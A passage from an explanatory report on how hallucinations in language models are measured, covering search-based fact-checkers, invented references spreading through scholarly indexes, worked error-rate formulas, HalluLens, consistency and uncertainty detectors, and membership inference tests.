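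In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties, saying that small factual claims are hard to classify because of their "nuanced phrasing" and because nobody knows whether the training data contains them. Better search software can help with the phrasing, but it cannot show what was in the training data.

### What search-based fact-checkers measure

Several automatic fact-checkers deal with the phrasing by having a language model read the search results. The best known is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, a language model splits an answer into separate claims and writes search queries for each one. It then reads what Google returns and marks each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. A procedure of this kind in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) allows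 up to five rounds of searching per claim and calculates

score = supported claims / (supported claims + unsupported claims)

with the irrelevant claims left out.

Such a checker could handle the Austen claim much better than a quoted search, because it can recognise that a page about *First Impressions* is relevant. But it checks whether the web supports the claim today. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes SAFE as widening the source of knowledge to the entire internet, and no model was trained on all of that, so the checker can label a claim "supported" because of a page that wasn't in the model's training data.

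Two methods that search the same web can reach opposite verdicts on a claim, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A quoted search for that sentence would return plenty of pages, so the rule that Agrawal and colleagues used for titles would label it grounded. A checker like SAFE would read those pages, find most of them calling the claim a myth, and probably mark it unsupported. The quoted search tests whether anyone has written the sentence, which is closer to testing for grounding, while SAFE tests whether the evidence favours the claim, which is closer to testing for truth.

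The verdicts also depend on where the checker looks, as Huang and colleagues found in UFO, a 2024 study cited in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). *FactAlign* (2024) gives an idea of the size of the effect. It followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its claim counts had a correlation with SAFE's of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

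They concluded that the change made very little difference, which is fair if the aim is to rank models. But the lower figure is for unsupported claims, which are the ones that matter to someone looking for fabrications. It makes sense that these depend more on the source, because a widely known fact has support both in Wikipedia and elsewhere on the web, while an obscure one may have support on some website but not in Wikipedia.

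Researchers also disagree about which claims to count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports Song and colleagues' argument that checking claims for relevance, as some of these tools do, discards many verifiable ones. Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Two tools could therefore give the same answer different scores even if their results match on every claim they both check.

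Some newer tools save time by searching less. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a checker called FaStFact first tests how confident its language model is about each claim to avoid unnecessary searches. When FaStFact judges a claim without searching, the verdict comes from what its model learned in training, so a reader would also need that model's training data to trace the verdict to its source.

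## Where the web and the training data differ

A web search can miss text that was in the training data, leading a reader to conclude wrongly that the model made a claim up. It can also find support for a made-up claim on a page the model never learned from, so the reader doesn't count the claim as a hallucination. The first error makes a measured hallucination rate too high, and the second makes it too low.

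### Training text that a search misses

A developer's crawler copies a page, and the copy can stay in the corpus after the page changes or disappears. Suppose a conference listed its speakers on a website in 2021 and the organisers took the site down in 2023. In 2026, a model trained on the copy might correctly name one of the speakers, but a web search would find no support for the answer. The Wayback Machine might still have the page, though someone would usually need the old address to find it.

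Books and newspaper archives that a developer buys or licenses may never have been on the open web. A search will usually confirm that a book exists, because libraries and shops list its title, but it often can't show what a particular page says. Similarly, usually only the title and abstract of a paywalled journal article are public. So a quoted search can work well for titles, as it did for Agrawal and colleagues, but still miss many claims that a model learned from the full texts.

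A web search cannot find private training text, such as customers' conversations with a chatbot, or synthetic text that a developer never publishes. Suppose one model invents a paper title while generating training data for a second model, which later repeats it. The title appears in the second model's training data even though the paper does not exist, and nobody outside the company can find the text it came from.

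OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to say how often missing text leads to a false label.

Researchers have measured how often a reference that looks invented turns out to be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented after manual checks. Most of the others had errors in their details or were acceptable variants of a real reference. The checks were deliberately conservative, so a few more may have been invented.

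Topaz and colleagues' automated audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, did much better. Its precision was 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, so about one in eleven flags was wrong. But both studies checked whether references exist, and their errors come from faulty details and gaps in public indexes. A model's training data can also include text that was never public, which neither figure accounts for.

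### Web pages the model never saw

Every model's training data ends at some date, but the web keeps growing. On arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,465,145 preprints from January 2020 to August 2025, or about 21,500 a month. If a model's training data ends a year before someone uses it, a search can find roughly 260,000 arXiv titles that the model could not have learned.

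A model will rarely guess one of those titles exactly, but other recent facts are easier to guess. Suppose its training data ends before an election with two candidates. If it picks one as the winner, it will be right about half the time. When it is right, a search will find thousands of pages that confirm the guess. Restricting the search to older pages would help a little, but the dates that search engines assign to pages are often unreliable, and developers may not reveal when they stopped collecting data for each stage of training.

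Older pages can be missing from the corpus too, because developers filter what their crawlers collect. They typically remove duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on automatic quality tests. Search engines serve a different purpose and may keep many of these pages, but only the developer knows which ones it removed.

Some websites also refuse to let AI companies collect their pages. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages each named crawler may visit. A newspaper can use it to admit Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, and refuse GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Its articles then appear in search results but may be missing from OpenAI's corpus.

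Without the corpus, a reader who knows that a newspaper's robots.txt file blocks GPTBot still can't tell whether a particular article was in the training data. Crawlers can ignore the file, other sites may have copied the article, and OpenAI may have collected it before announcing GPTBot in August 2023.

### How invented references become searchable

Some web pages a model never saw contain false information generated by other models. For example, an author asks a chatbot for references, copies a nonexistent one into a paper, and the paper goes online. Anyone who later searches for that reference's title will find it cited in the paper.

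To estimate how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues compared the share of references that matched nothing in scholarly databases to the share before chatbots became common. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (a server for biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical papers) and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers.

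Review removes few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions.

Reviewers at leading AI conferences also miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

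Invented references were still becoming more common in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* audit found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on teaching computer science, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

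These counts show the same trend but differ in scale. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 invented references in about three years of papers from PubMed Central, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in that archive for August 2025 alone. Part of the gap probably comes from the methods. As CIDRAP describes it, the audit looked up the identifier in each reference and compared the record with the citation, so it may have missed invented references without identifiers. Zhao and colleagues estimated the total without identifying which references were invented.

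An invented reference can also get its own entry in Google Scholar. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar extracts the reference list from each paper it indexes and tries to match every reference to a document it already has. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labeled "CITATION" and usually without a link to a text. These entries let Google Scholar count citations of printed books and other works it can't read. But an entry for an invented paper looks the same, and its citation count rises whenever someone else copies the reference.

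In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes receiving a manuscript, as editor of a journal, that cited him as the author of "Education Governance and Datafication", a paper he had never written. When he searched for the title, he found another reference to it, dated 2022, which listed Nelli Piattoeva as his co-author and gave a different journal, with a volume and page numbers. He had written with Piattoeva, but not that paper.

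By the time Tay looked into the nonexistent paper, it had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the paper, and it replied that the paper existed, based on a web page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as false by finding a social-media post from the supposed authors, but its answer changed with the prompt.

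A chatbot may not have invented this title. Some papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Tay thinks at least some of the early citations were ordinary human errors. He is less sure of the dates, because the papers come from very poor sources. A later analysis, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, describes the AI-generated versions as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

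A quoted search would now label this title as grounded, whichever model produced it. The label is correct if the model's training data included one of the papers that cite the title, because the model then repeated an existing error. Otherwise, the model made up the title and the search result matches it only by coincidence.

Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both warn that future models may learn invented references from published papers. Tay doubts that this happens much, because each invented reference is a tiny fraction of the training data, though he knows of no direct test. Topaz and colleagues found that models almost never repeated fifty published fake references, which supports his view. The title "Education Governance and Datafication" is generic enough that several models could produce it independently.

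An index can also match an invented reference to a real paper. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. He did not recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

Checkers can avoid some of this by choosing their sources carefully. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other scholarly indexes, do not appear to create entries for references they can't match, according to Tay. Checkers can also restrict how they use web searches. In Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), they let a language model search the web for references missing from the databases. The model could clear a reference but could not label it invented, and people checked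 the rest. This keeps a real work from being labeled invented because a search failed, but it doesn't prevent errors like ChatGPT's with the Williamson paper, where the search cleared a false reference.

The published counts of fabricated references have the same weakness. CIDRAP reports that the *Lancet* audit called a reference fabricated only if it was in none of four databases, including Google Scholar. An invented paper with a Google Scholar entry would presumably have passed, so the audit tends to miss the inventions that a later search is most likely to confirm.

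### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model makes 1,000 claims, 600 grounded and 400 fabricated, so its true fabrication rate is 40%. A search finds support for 90% of the grounded claims and, for the reasons above, for 5% of the fabricated ones.

| | Search finds support | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Fabricated | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

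Anyone using the search would report a fabrication rate of 44%, which is fairly close to 40%. But 60 of the 440 claims labelled fabricated, about one in seven, are grounded.

Now suppose the search finds only 70% of the grounded claims, perhaps because the model learned more from licensed books. It misses the other 180, so the measured rate rises to 56%, even though the model fabricates claims exactly as often as before. Of the 560 claims labelled fabricated, 180 are grounded, which is almost a third.

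In general, let *g* be the share of claims that are grounded, *s* the share of grounded claims that the search finds, and *u* the share of fabricated claims that it finds anyway. Then

measured fabrication rate = g(1 − s) + (1 − g)(1 − u)

share of "fabricated" labels that are wrong = g(1 − s) / measured fabrication rate

The true rate is 1 − *g*. Subtracting it from the measured rate gives

error in the measured rate = g(1 − s) − (1 − g)u

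The two kinds of mistake shift the measured rate in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. If the search in the first example found 15% of the fabricated claims instead of 5%, it would miss 60 grounded claims and wrongly accept 60 fabricated ones. The measured rate would be 40%, which is correct, but 120 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. A correct overall rate is therefore no evidence that the individual labels are correct.

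By the same formula, a search ranks two models correctly if *s* and *u* are the same for both and *s* is larger than *u*, because the model that fabricates more will then have the higher measured rate. But *s* and *u* depend on what each developer collected. The searches that found 90% and 70% of the grounded claims could have been run on two models that both fabricate 40% of their claims. The model with the 70% result, trained on more licensed text, would have a measured rate of 56% and the other 44%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first was less reliable.

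### Why an outsider cannot correct the result

If we knew *s* and *u*, we could work backwards from the measured rate to the true one:

true fabrication rate = (measured rate − (1 − s)) / (s − u)

For the first search, this gives (0.44 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. This is possible because they can try the test on people whose condition they already know.

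An outsider has no such group of claims. Estimating *s* requires taking a sample of claims known to be grounded and counting how many the search finds. Estimating *u* requires a sample known to be fabricated. Identifying either sample requires the training data. Human experts can't replace that data, since the experts in Agrawal and colleagues' study also searched the web. A model with open training data would provide both samples, but the error rates measured on its claims may not apply to a model trained on other text.

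That leaves one measured number and three unknown ones. Each row of this table is consistent with a measured rate of 44%:

| Grounded claims found (*s*) | Fabricated claims found (*u*) | True fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 63% |
| 99% | 5% | 46% |
| 90% | 5% | 40% |
| 70% | 5% | 22% |

Without some assumption about *s* and *u*, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if every claim was grounded and the search missed 44% of them, and 100% if every claim was fabricated and the search found support for 56% of them.

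The bottom row of the table is unlikely for paper titles, because almost every title in a reference list turns up in a search and a long invented title seldom appears by accident. It's much less clear what to assume about claims such as someone's former employer or the date of a local event. Their sources are more likely to have disappeared or to have always been private, and short answers are easier to guess.

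### Testing only what is almost certainly in or out

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking only about things that are almost certainly in the training data or almost certainly absent from it, so they don't need a search to decide which. Bang and colleagues built the open-domain part of HalluLens on this idea, using Wikipedia for questions about facts in the training data and made-up names for questions about things absent from it.

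The short Wikipedia questions come from a collection of 44,754 well-written articles. Bang and colleagues rank the articles by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when other articles lead to a page through few links. They use this score as a rough guide to how often the training data covers a subject. They then divide the articles into ten difficulty levels and pick 500 from each.

For each article, a language model reads one section and writes a question that the section answers. In a separate step, it writes an answer of at most ten words. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of these answers and found 97% correct. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train a model on the test.

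Since the answer should be in the training data, a model's failure to respond counts as a "false refusal". If the model does respond, another model compares its response with the expected answer, and anything incorrect or unverifiable counts as a hallucination. It is reasonable to assume that the training data includes Wikipedia, which is free, well known and easy to collect, but another website may still have supported a wrong answer.

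Bang and colleagues' second task asks for longer answers. It uses only the five easier levels, because models would refuse to answer too many questions about obscure subjects for the results to be useful.

To make up names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, software swaps words between real names, producing results such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checks that the new name isn't listed in a database. For shops, events and products, two language models suggest names and a third combines them. Bang and colleagues then look up each name with Brave Search and keep it only if the search finds nothing. They ask a model to describe the thing and count how often it responds as if the thing existed.

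| Model | Swapped species and medicine names accepted | Made-up shops, events and products accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. All three models were more easily fooled by a plausible Latin name or drug name than by a plausible shop name, perhaps because many real species and medicines have equally unfamiliar names.

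The check for absence again uses the web as a proxy for the training data, but here the proxy should work well. A newly invented name is unlikely to be in any corpus, and an empty search makes it less likely still. The species names are slightly less certain to be absent. Bang and colleagues describe their database as holding over 145,000 records, while biologists have named about two million species, so a swapped name could occasionally belong to a real species. That should be rare, since most combinations of a genus and a species name do not belong to any known species.

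In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out that the test with made-up names measures whether a model fails to decline, but doesn't identify the fabricated statements in its response. In one example from Bang and colleagues, a Claude model describes a nonexistent plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then adds that it can't confidently say more. The test counts this as a failure, just as it would a page of invented detail.

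Also, the false name comes from the person asking, whereas a model that invents a reference generates the title itself. A developer could train a model to flag unfamiliar names in questions without making it any less likely to invent names of its own.

Most claims that a reader would want to check are neither in a good Wikipedia article nor newly made up. They concern things like a minor researcher's affiliation, a regional court case or a conference paper with few citations, any of which may or may not have been in the training data. The largest gap in HalluLens is that it has no questions of this kind, because nobody without the corpus could say what a correct response would be.

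Models may behave differently in that middle ground. Even within Wikipedia, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on obscure articles than on prominent ones, while Llama 3.1 405B hallucinated at a fairly steady rate and declined to answer more often on the obscure articles. Many facts outside Wikipedia are more obscure than anything in it, so a model's score on the Wikipedia questions probably understates how often it makes things up about those facts.

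These questions also cannot provide the missing values of *s* and *u*. A search would find nearly all the Wikipedia facts, because Wikipedia is one of the most visible sites on the web. But the search would find none of the made-up shops, events or products, because Bang and colleagues removed every name that a search could find. Estimating the error rates from these questions would therefore give an *s* close to 100% and a *u* close to zero, even if the search performed badly on ordinary claims.

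## What the model's own answers reveal

A reader who cannot see the training data can still question the model. If the model learned about a paper from many documents, it probably learned the authors' names along with the title. If it made up the title, it has to make up the authors too, and it may give different names each time it is asked. Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to build a test that needs neither the training data nor a search engine.

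### Direct and indirect queries

A direct query asks the model whether a reference exists. Agrawal and colleagues tried three wordings. The first only asks the question, the second adds that a language model produced the reference, and the third also lists other references for comparison. They asked each question ten times, with random sampling so that the replies could vary. The score is the share of replies containing "yes", and an empty or garbled reply counts as a no.

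An indirect query asks for a detail that the model would know only if it had learned about the paper:

1. Ask the model who wrote the paper, in three separate sessions, so that no answer can influence another.
2. Ask the same model to compare the lists of authors in pairs and estimate how much they overlap, from 0 to 100%.
3. Average the estimates. A reply that doesn't list any authors gets an overlap of 0.

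One example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one session the model named Mark Braverman and three others as the authors, and in another it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The lists have no names in common, which suggests that the model was guessing.

The method comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who are guessing will often agree that a suspect held a gun, but they will rarely describe it the same way. Similarly, a model that tends to answer "yes" will say that almost any title is real, but it is less likely to invent the same four authors when asked twice who wrote the paper.

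For GPT-4 in 2023, the best direct query had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect query 0.878. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grounded title scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The indirect query did better than the direct ones on ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Neither kind worked well on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model.

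The random samples of GPT-4's titles show how the indirect scores were distributed:

| Indirect score | Labelled grounded | Labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 26 |

"Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", the invented title from the start of this report, and "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization", a real title, both scored 0. GPT-4 may have learned the real title without learning who wrote the paper, so inconsistent answers do not prove that a title is fabricated.

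Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and say that a publication index is better for anyone who only wants to catch invented references. They hoped the approach would extend to claims that no index covers, for example by asking a model for distinguishing details of the things it mentions.

### An invented book with consistent authors

GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, the model named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Because the three answers match, the test classifies the invented title as grounded.

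The two names are so closely tied to the first four words of the title that the extra words at the end did not change the answer. Asking a hundred times instead of three would probably produce the same names. Asking for the publisher might not help either, since GPT-4 could give the real textbook's publisher every time.

The same thing happened with an invented title that began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", the name of a classic book by John Tukey. The model named Tukey in two of its three answers. The test is therefore weakest on inventions that closely resemble something real, which are also the ones most likely to fool a reader. Direct queries have a similar weakness, because a model may accept a plausible title such as "A survey on X" when no such survey exists.

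### What the web labels do to the scores

These AUCs measure agreement with labels from Bing searches, the only labels Agrawal and colleagues had for the full set of titles, so every title the search mislabelled affected the detector's score.

If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull the AUC towards 0.5. Let *a* be the share of "grounded" labels that are wrong and *b* the share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong. Then

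measured AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

In the first worked example in the previous section, 20 of 560 "grounded" labels and 60 of 440 "hallucinated" labels were wrong. With those error rates, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would appear to have an AUC of about 0.87. The real error rates for paper titles are probably lower.

The errors may also be related to the scores. A search engine is more likely to miss an obscure paper, and a model is less likely to reproduce its authors correctly. GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers about who wrote "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", the real title that Bing missed, and the evaluation counted this as a success for the indirect query. If the title was in GPT-4's training data, the search and the detector made the same mistake, and such cases inflate the AUC.

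The reverse can happen with generic titles. ChatGPT's "Network Service Assurance" and "Advanced Logic Synthesis" both exist, so Bing labelled them grounded, but the indirect query gave each a score of 0. The evaluation counts both as detector errors. But ChatGPT could easily have guessed these titles, and if it did, the errors are in the labels.

### Semantic entropy and probes

Semantic entropy applies the same idea to any question. Software samples several answers from the model and groups those that mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the simplest version of the score is

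semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose we ask a model ten times when Austen completed the manuscript of *Pride and Prejudice*. Seven answers give 1797 in various wordings, two give 1796 and one gives 1813. The entropy is 0.80, where 0 would mean that all ten agreed and 2.30 that all ten differed. A high value suggests that the model is guessing, but a question with many correct answers, such as a request for any paper on cloud security, would also produce one. A low value can mislead in the same way as the Hillier and Lieberman answers, because a model can repeat the same false answer every time.

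A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state, instead of its answers, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers train it on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while generating text, recorded for many answers they have already labelled right or wrong. Other internal methods need no labels. They check whether the activations look unusual, or measure how the model distributes its attention over the text. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so an outsider can use them on DeepSeek-R1 but not on GPT-5.

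Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on four tasks and three small models from 2023. Most measures did clearly better than chance on short questions about Wikipedia, where the group that includes semantic entropy was one of the two best groups. Most were much closer to chance on answers written from a supplied document. Measures that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and none was reliable on all four.

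When Llama 2 13B answered from a supplied document, the length of its answer alone predicted hallucination better than any of the 46 measures. Length had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best measure, which uses attention. Longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong, and the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth.

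Measures of how unusual the activations look did particularly badly. Two of them were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues sensibly suggest this is because the model generates hallucinations in the same way as its other answers, so the activations need not look unusual.

### What the detectors' labels record

None of the labels in that comparison records whether an answer was in the training data:

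| Task | An answer counts as a hallucination if |
|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia questions | it disagrees with the expected answer |
| Long answers about Wikipedia subjects | Wikipedia supports too few of its claims |
| Questions about made-up things | the model accepts that the thing exists |
| Answers from a supplied document | the document contradicts or fails to support any part |

The first three tasks come from HalluLens, with its reliance on Wikipedia and made-up names.

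The studies that introduced these detectors mostly used a simpler rule. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes several that compared each answer with a short reference answer and labelled it a hallucination if the wording differed too much. Two of these tested detectors that use a model's internal state. In their 2024 study of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether sentence-length answers meant the same as the expected answer. They checked the claims in longer biographies by hand and labelled them true or false.

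Labellers who compare answers with a short reference can disagree when an answer adds true information. Suppose the reference answer is "Jane Austen" and the model replies, "Jane Austen, who published it in 1813". The date is correct, but the reference doesn't contain it. Labellers will mark the reply as a hallucination if they check whether the reference supports everything in it, but not if they check whether anything in it is false.

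Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this matters on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual errors. They had seven language models label the same answers twice, first with instructions to check for support in the reference and then for factual errors. The table shows agreement with the human labels on the 300 answers written by Mistral 7B, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

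| Labelling model | Told to check for support | Told to check for errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Under the first instructions, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinations, including 144 of the 147 that the person had judged correct. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two sets of instructions, apparently because it interpreted the first set more loosely. Two people who labelled the same subset of answers had a kappa of 0.81, so some disagreement remained even with the better instructions.

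A detector's published score therefore depends partly on the instructions its evaluators gave the labelling model. Better instructions make the labels more accurate about whether an answer is true, as Valjakka and colleagues intend, but whether the answer is grounded is a separate question.

### Asking the same question in other words

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, try to separate errors by whether the model could have answered correctly. They count only confident errors as hallucinations. Their re-elicitation test starts with a question that a model has answered wrongly and asks it again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds any information. The question then gets one of three labels:

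- semantic illusion, if any of the replies is correct;
- expressed uncertainty, if none is correct but at least one admits to being unsure;
- confabulation, if every reply is wrong and confident.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions, using up to 30 paraphrases of each. About ten paraphrases were enough for the labels to settle down. The instructions mattered more, as the share of wrongly answered questions with each label shows:

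| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also tried: if uncertain, say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

One instruction allowing the models to admit ignorance removed nearly all the confabulations. This is encouraging for users, but it also means that the label depends on the prompt as well as on what the model knows.

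Kim and colleagues treat a correct reply as evidence that the model had access to the knowledge all along. But when a question has few possible answers, a correct reply could be a lucky guess. A model that picked a birth month at random each time would have a 58% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and a 93% chance in thirty. The test would then count the original error as a semantic illusion even though the model lacked the knowledge. The problem should be smaller for names, which are much harder to guess. But in the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the correct answer, so some lucky guesses would not be surprising.

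They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same questions. Seven of these detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty, and the table shows the share of wrong answers that they missed, on average:

| Instructions used for labelling | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 36% | 34% | 23% |
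| "I don't know" also allowed | 36% | 50% | 31% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors are better at flagging expressed uncertainty than confident errors, which are more dangerous because readers get no warning. That fits how the detectors work, but the averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Results varied widely across the seven methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, and the first row's figure for expressed uncertainty comes from only 2% of the questions.

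The result is also harder to interpret because a question is labeled as expressed uncertainty if the model admits uncertainty in any version of it, even if its reply to the original wording was confident and wrong. The detectors received only the original wording, so they may have flagged some confident errors that a reader would want flagged, on subjects where the model would have admitted ignorance if invited to.

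Among the uncertainty methods, detectors that use the model's internal states did best on confabulations, and those that rely on its stated uncertainty did worst. This is plausible, since a confident answer contains no words of doubt to detect. But the internal-state group has only four methods, and Kim and colleagues also count two of them in other groups, which makes the comparison less reliable.

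Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, because it "may be stored but unretrievable, or absent from training". They write that a model may confabulate in either case, because the fact was never in the training data or because the model didn't learn it well enough to recall it.

The labels also concern the answer the model should have given rather than the one it gave, so they don't measure grounding. By this test, a model that always insists that people use 10% of their brains would be confabulating, no matter how many training documents support the myth.

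### Membership inference

Membership inference is closer to the question of origins because it tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Most versions assume that a model predicts text better if it was trained on that text. They treat a low loss on a passage as a sign of membership, and calculating that loss requires the model's token probabilities.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, devised a test that needs only the model's written output. It gives the model the first half of a passage and asks it to continue, usually 50 times. It then measures how much of the real second half appears in each continuation:

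coverage = words in the real ending that belong to a matching run of at least L words / all words in the real ending

The method counts tokens, but this example uses words for simplicity. Suppose the real ending is "the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues", and the model writes "the judge refused to suspend the law until the case ends". With *L* set to 3, the only match is "refused to suspend the law". That is five of the eleven words, so the coverage is 0.45. The test combines the scores from all the continuations, for instance by taking the highest, and predicts that the passage was in the training data if the result is above a chosen threshold.

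The results vary widely with the set of passages. These are the AUCs for coverage:

| Passages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous books against books published after 2023 | 0.84–0.91 | – | – |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 against articles from after March 2024 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Old against new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

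The main criticism of such tests, which Hallinan and colleagues accept, is that old and new texts differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. An article from 2015 covers people and events that thousands of other pages also discuss, so a model can continue it fairly well without having been trained on it. The model was not trained on any such pages about an event from 2024. A high score in the second row may show only that the test separates old subjects from new ones.

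The last set was meant to reduce this problem by comparing two versions of the same article, and GPT-4's score fell from 0.84 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Some of that fall may have occurred because two versions of an article can share many sentences, so a model that had memorised the old one would also continue parts of the new one correctly. But the result gives little reason to trust the test on a single document. Having the weights did not help much either, since tests that used the loss of older Llama models scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on the same set.

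Hallinan and colleagues also base some labels on the assumption that old Wikipedia articles and famous books were in OpenAI's training data. Their labels for the Tülu models are reliable because the fine-tuning data is public, and coverage scored 0.72 to 0.85 on those models. However, the passages left out of that data came from different instruction datasets, so the test may again have picked up differences in style or subject.

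Hallinan and colleagues also conclude that newer OpenAI models resist these tests better. The last row of the table supports this by a small margin, but in the row above it, the newer models were much easier to test than GPT-3.5. Their data therefore don't show whether newer models are more resistant overall.

### From a document to a claim

Suppose a model claims that Jane Austen completed a manuscript in 1797, and a perfect membership test shows that a biography of her was in the model's training data. If the biography gives that date, the claim has at least some support, but the test cannot show whether it does. Someone has to read the biography, which may give a different year or not mention the manuscript. They also need the edition that was in the training data, since a later one may have added or corrected the date.

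A negative result is even less useful, because a model trained without the biography could still have learned the date from a lecture, a school website or another biography.

The invented cloud-computing title poses a more basic problem because the reader has a claim but no document to test. They could run the test on the title itself by giving the model "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in" and checking whether it adds "Cloud Computing". It very likely would, because that ending is common. Models can sometimes complete much longer passages that were not in their training data, so correctly predicting two words is almost no evidence that the title was.

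## Searching a training corpus that is open

With an open corpus such as OLMo 2's, anyone can search for a title instead of guessing from the model's behaviour whether it is in the training data. Search tools build a sorted index in advance, because reading all 4.6 trillion tokens for every query would be far too slow.

### How a suffix array works

Most of these tools rely on a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from a given word to the end. The sentence "grid computing came before cloud computing" has six words and therefore six suffixes, listed here in alphabetical order:

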